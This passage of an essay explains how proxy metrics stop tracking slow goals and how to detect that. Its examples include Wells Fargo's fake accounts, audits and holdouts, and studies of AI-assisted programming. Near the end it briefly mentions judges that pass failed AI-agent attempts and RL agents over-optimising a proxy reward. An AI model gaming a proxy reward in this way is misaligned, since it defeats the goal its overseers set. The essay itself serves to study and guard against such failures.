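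*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, says that Google halved advertising on mobile devices because of it. More adverts bring in more money at first, but the extra ones are less relevant, and people gradually look at and click on adverts less. Suppose removing the weakest adverts immediately cuts revenue by 6 per cent. The company earns more in the long run if people click on the remaining ones at least 6.4 per cent more often.

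Google's result may not carry over to every platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension, and found that hiding 82 per cent of the adverts raised time on Facebook by only 6 per cent. This is consistent with Google's result, because people can learn to ignore adverts without leaving the site. Replacing targeted adverts with untargeted ones sharply reduced both clicks on adverts and long-run use, so relevance seems to have mattered on Facebook too.

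### Wells Fargo

Google could detect ad blindness because people had seen the bad adverts and reacted to them. Customers of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, kept trusting it for years because they didn't know what its staff were doing.

The bank's strategy was to sell more products to the customers it already had. It reported the average number of products per household to investors and treated the figure as a sign of deep and lasting relationships. That was plausible, since someone who trusts a bank with her current account may well bring it her savings and her mortgage, but opening another account for her doesn't make her trust the bank more. By 2013 the average had passed six, and the bank was aiming for eight under the slogan "going for gr-eight".

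Managers turned the goal into sales quotas, and branch staff who missed them could lose their bonuses or their jobs. In a September 2016 consent order, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that employees had opened accounts without customers' consent and moved money into some of them from customers' existing accounts. Employees had also ordered debit cards that customers hadn't requested and invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The bank's own analysis identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. In 2017, a review covering a longer period raised the total to about 3.5 million. Both figures count suspicious accounts, so some were probably genuine.

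| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | $100 million |
| September 2016 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | $35 million |
| September 2016 | City and County of Los Angeles | $50 million |
| February 2018 | Federal Reserve | Limit on the bank's total assets, lifted in June 2025 |
| February 2020 | Department of Justice and Securities and Exchange Commission | $3 billion |

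The Bureau traced only about $2.4 million in fees to the suspicious accounts. In the 2020 settlement, which covered conduct from 2002 to 2016, the bank also admitted damaging some customers' credit ratings and misusing their personal information.

Customers reacted once they found out. In October 2016, the month after the first penalties, people opened 44 per cent fewer consumer current accounts than a year earlier. Part of the drop occurred because the bank had just abolished its sales quotas and some of the earlier accounts had been fake. Closures by existing customers rose only slightly, perhaps because they still trusted the bank or didn't want the trouble of moving.

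Wells Fargo had evidence of the problem much earlier. A 2017 report by its independent directors found that as the quotas rose, customers added money beyond the opening deposit to a smaller share of their new accounts. When the bank eased the quotas, the share recovered. This evidence about the bank's trustworthiness was available while customers still trusted it. A survey asking customers whether they trusted the bank would have missed the problem, because many of those affected didn't know the accounts existed. The bank could have found it by phoning a random sample of new account holders to ask whether they had opened the account.

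## How can one tell that a metric has stopped tracking the goal?

Wells Fargo could check its metric by asking customers, who already knew which accounts they had opened. For most slow goals, nobody knows the outcome yet. A metric can stop tracking the goal years before the evidence arrives, and people will keep using it in the meantime.

Suppose a charity trains unemployed people and pays its staff a bonus for each trainee who finds a job within 30 days. Its real goal is for those people to be in work two years later, and so far 70 per cent of them have been. Staff can earn more by training people better or by steering them into jobs that won't last. The charity's results would look the same in either case for two years.

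### Early warning signs

The charity can check immediately whether the group it measures has changed. If 60 of 100 trainees find jobs, the placement rate is 60 per cent. If staff persuade the 20 weakest to drop out and don't count them, the rate becomes 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, though nobody else has found work. Dividing by everyone who enrolled would keep the rate at 60 per cent. The Texas high schools that moved weak pupils into special education raised their pass rates the same way, and a count of exempt pupils would have shown this years before anyone knew what those pupils earned.

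An organization can also record a companion measure, one that should improve with progress toward the goal but isn't rewarded. In Chicago, the separate state test served as a companion to the test that carried penalties. Manheim suggests watching repeat sales and customer satisfaction when a company rewards its sales staff for selling. A charity that helps people find work might record how many of the jobs are permanent. A companion measure stops being independent once managers bring it up in appraisals, and it may share the metric's flaws, as a second test on the same narrow syllabus would.

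A third sign is bunching, when unusually many cases fall just on the right side of a threshold. If many trainees start work on day 29 or 30 and few on day 31 or 32, staff are probably working to the deadline. Bunching doesn't mean the trainees are worse off. Waits in English emergency departments bunched just below the four-hour target, yet the target seems to have reduced deaths.

These checks can reveal that people have changed their behaviour, but not how that change affects the late outcome. They also miss failures that involve no gaming, as in the heart trial CAST, where only the deaths revealed the problem.

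### Random audits

To find out whether trainees are still in work, the charity has to follow some of them for two years. It should choose them at random, so that staff can't pick their successes.

How many it needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to notice. Suppose the true success rate drops from 70 to 60 per cent. The charity accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance (the *power*) of noticing the fall. The usual formula gives

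n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 172

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. In practice, the charity would sound the alarm if 108 or fewer of the 172 were still in work. To notice a fall to 65 per cent it would need about 676 cases. The formula also treats the old rate of 70 per cent as exactly right. If that figure came from an audit too, each audit would need about 356.

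The warning still comes late. If the charity places 1,000 people a year and audits 15 a month, it needs almost a year to fill the sample and another two years to get the last results. By then it will have placed nearly 3,000 people while relying on a misleading score. Auditing everybody would fill the sample in about two months, but the charity would still have to wait two years for the last results.

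Missing answers can hide the fall altogether. Suppose only 60 per cent are still in work, and the charity traces 80 per cent of them but only half of the others. Among the people it traces, 71 per cent will have jobs. If the old figure of 70 per cent came from complete records, the rate will seem almost unchanged.

A small audit also can't reliably show which of two similar metrics is better. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) checked automatic judges' verdicts on AI agents against what the agents had achieved. A judge using the paper's new method passed 11.5 per cent of failed attempts, compared with 17.3 per cent for an ordinary judge. The difference came from three cases, all in the new judge's favour. If the two judges were equally good, all three cases would favour the same judge a quarter of the time.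 The paper's focus on false passes is still sensible, because when people choose by score, a failure with a high score does the most damage. An audit should therefore include plenty of high scorers.

### Holdouts

An audit can show that success has fallen, but the cause could be a recession rather than the bonus. A holdout helps to separate these explanations. The charity could choose some offices at random to carry on without the bonus, then compare their trainees' later employment with that of trainees at the other offices. A recession should affect both groups, so a difference between them would suggest that the bonus had an effect. The holdout would need more trainees than the 356 per group that a comparison of individuals requires, because trainees at the same office share a manager and a local job market.

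Facebook discovered the late benefit of its quality filters through a holdout. But somebody has to maintain the old version for a holdout, and some people miss out on real improvements. The experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected still thought that at least a few long experiments were often worth these drawbacks, and that a company can't validate a proxy without any.

A long holdout can also be hard to interpret because companies often keep changing the version everyone else gets. The final gap then reflects all the changes together and doesn't show which one did the harm.

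### Shared noise across experiments

A company that has completed many long experiments can check whether the changes that raised the proxy early also raised the outcome later. It can plot each experiment's estimated late effect on the outcome against its estimated early effect on the proxy and fit a line, but the line can slope upwards even if the true effects are unrelated.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to errors shared by the estimates of the short-term and long-term effects, which come from the same people. If chance puts more keen viewers into the treated group, that group will watch more in the first week and keep more subscribers six months later, even if the change had no effect.

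Let s and y be an experiment's true early and late effects, and let e and u be the chance errors in the estimates of them. If the errors are independent of the true effects, then with many experiments the slope of the line approaches

(Cov(s, y) + Cov(e, u)) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Cov(e, u) is the shared noise. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the shared noise, because each experiment brings new errors of the same kind. The company only becomes more confident in the wrong slope. Larger experiments help because they make the errors smaller.

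The company can fix this by randomly splitting the people in each experiment into two halves, A and B, each with its own treated and control groups. It estimates the early effect from half A and the late effect from half B. The errors now come from different people, so they are independent and Cov(e, u) is zero.

A simple line through these new points would be too flat, because errors in the early effects still inflate the bottom of the fraction, and halving the sample doubles their variance. The method that Bibaut and colleagues recommend avoids this too, by using both halves' early effects:

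slope = Cov(early effect in A, late effect in B) / Cov(early effect in A, early effect in B)

Suppose the true early effects have a variance of 1, the errors in both estimates have a variance of 4, and the errors' covariance is 2. With a very large number of experiments, the methods would give these slopes:

| Method | If the true slope is 0 | If the true slope is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects from the same people | 0.40 | 0.34 |
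| Effects from different halves, simple line | 0 | −0.03 |
| Effects from different halves, corrected | 0 | −0.30 |

In the last column, changes that raise the proxy make the outcome worse, but the ordinary line suggests that they improve it.

A company can see how much of its own line's slope comes from noise by randomly shuffling which people count as treated. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the true effects are then zero, so any remaining link between the metric and the goal is false. In the example, the shuffled data would give a slope of 0.5.

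Splitting needs many experiments, because if most of them barely move the proxy, the denominator of the corrected fraction is close to zero and the estimate can vary widely. It also covers only the kinds of change that the company has already tried. A link learned from changes to notifications may not hold for changes to recommendations, and it may go out of date as notifications change.

### Manheim's four designs

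An organisation can also start with a metric that is harder to exploit. Manheim discusses four ways to do this, each with drawbacks.

Secrecy works best when people understand the goal but can't guess the measure. A school can say that an exam will cover fractions without revealing the questions. But secrecy seems unfair and is hard to maintain. People gradually work out the measure from who gets rewarded, and managers may leak it if their own results depend on it. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy suits measures that an organisation uses once and then replaces.

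The charity could announce three measures and randomly draw one at the end of the year to set bonuses, so that employees don't know in advance which will count. For an employee who cares only about her average bonus, this is the same as giving each measure a weight of one third, so it discourages gaming no more than an ordinary average would, though it makes her pay less predictable. Randomisation is more useful when an organisation randomly assigns different metrics to different groups, an option Manheim also mentions. The charity could then compare the groups' later employment to learn which metric worked best, so this design can detect a failing metric as well as discourage gaming.

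Using several measures reduces the pressure to neglect whatever a single metric omits. Manheim notes that if a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education count for nothing, and that even a rough measure of them would help. But more tests take more lesson time, and add little protection if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way. Each new measure also needs its own check for gaming.

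Setting the criteria afterwards lets evaluators see what people did before deciding what counts. If many of the charity's placements ended on day 31, the charity could leave those out. But staff can't predict what will earn a bonus, and evaluators can favour their friends. Manheim suggests publishing the possible measures in advance, allowing only changes to their weights, and having an outsider decide, though feedback would still come late.

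Manheim supports these suggestions with arguments and examples, not trials, so it is hard to say how much any of them reduces gaming. He also describes a milder option, using a metric only as a warning and attaching no reward to it. Such a metric can show that something is wrong without showing what, like a strange noise from a car engine. But it can be hard to keep people from attaching rewards and penalties to a useful metric. Britain's phonics check for children in their first year of formal schooling began as a way to find those who needed help with reading, but it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

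### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes building the best proxy available, pursuing it until things start to get worse, then stopping and building a better one. This requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling, which is much less than one would need to know to keep a proxy continuously up to date. The plan doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, because value might fall from the start.

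Neth doubts that people can always tell when to stop pursuing a proxy. They may be unable to measure some of what they value, the harm may be delayed, and a decline may have nothing to do with the proxy. Delay is the main obstacle for slow goals. Suppose the charity's bonus improves lasting employment for a year and then begins to reduce it. Because results take two years, the charity will keep receiving good results until the end of the third year, two years after the decline began. Stopping then can't help the people already placed, and some losses are irreversible.

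The charity could stop sooner by reacting to early warning signs, but it would have more false alarms. If it tests a companion measure on new trainees every month at the 5 per cent level, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. To cut that risk to 5 per cent a year, it would have to test at about the 0.4 per cent level each month, and it would then be slower to notice a real decline.

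Neth compares his proposal to *early stopping* in reinforcement learning, which Karwowski and colleagues suggested to avoid over-optimising a proxy reward. Their method assumes a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, and stops when further training could make the true reward fall, rather than waiting for a decline. This suits slow goals better in principle, but someone has to set the limit, and a charity with no late results has little basis for choosing one. A replacement proxy has the same problem, because nobody will know for another two years how well it predicts lasting employment.

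### Programmers using AI in 2026

Two recent studies of programmers show how much the early checks can reveal. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The metric was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the product per engineer per month.

The company reached its target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI alone would account for between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.1-fold increase.

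They also looked for signs that developers had gamed the target:

- The 246 developers who were active in both periods raised their output by slightly more than the average, so a change in who was measured doesn't explain the increase.
- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shrink.
- Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain that the researchers link to AI.
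- The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, a companion measure of quality, did not rise.

These results are good evidence against gaming, but the last is weaker evidence about quality. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Fast growth can also make the reverted share look too low. The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled in little over a year, growing by about 9 per cent a month. If faults typically took three months to be noticed, the reverts would relate to the smaller total of three months earlier, and dividing them by the current total would understate the rate by more than a fifth.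 He and colleagues accept that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work closer to its users. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

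| Measure | Output as a multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing and testing, slows the later stages. The number of releases could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements.

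Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of these apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them. The researchers can't tell which, and they had barely a year of data on the newest tools.

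If the outcome is software that people find useful, downloads and ratings are the closest of these measures, followed by releases and then lines of code. Downloads and ratings are still imperfect, because a free app that someone tries once counts as much as one they use every day, and an app written for one family may be useful to them without reaching ten ratings. Marketing and search rankings also affect both measures, which makes them a poor way to judge an individual programmer.

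The company's pull request count seems to have accurately reflected more and larger changes, but nobody measured what those changes did for its customers. The company could learn more by checking a random sample of merged changes a year later to see whether customers use them and whether they have caused faults.
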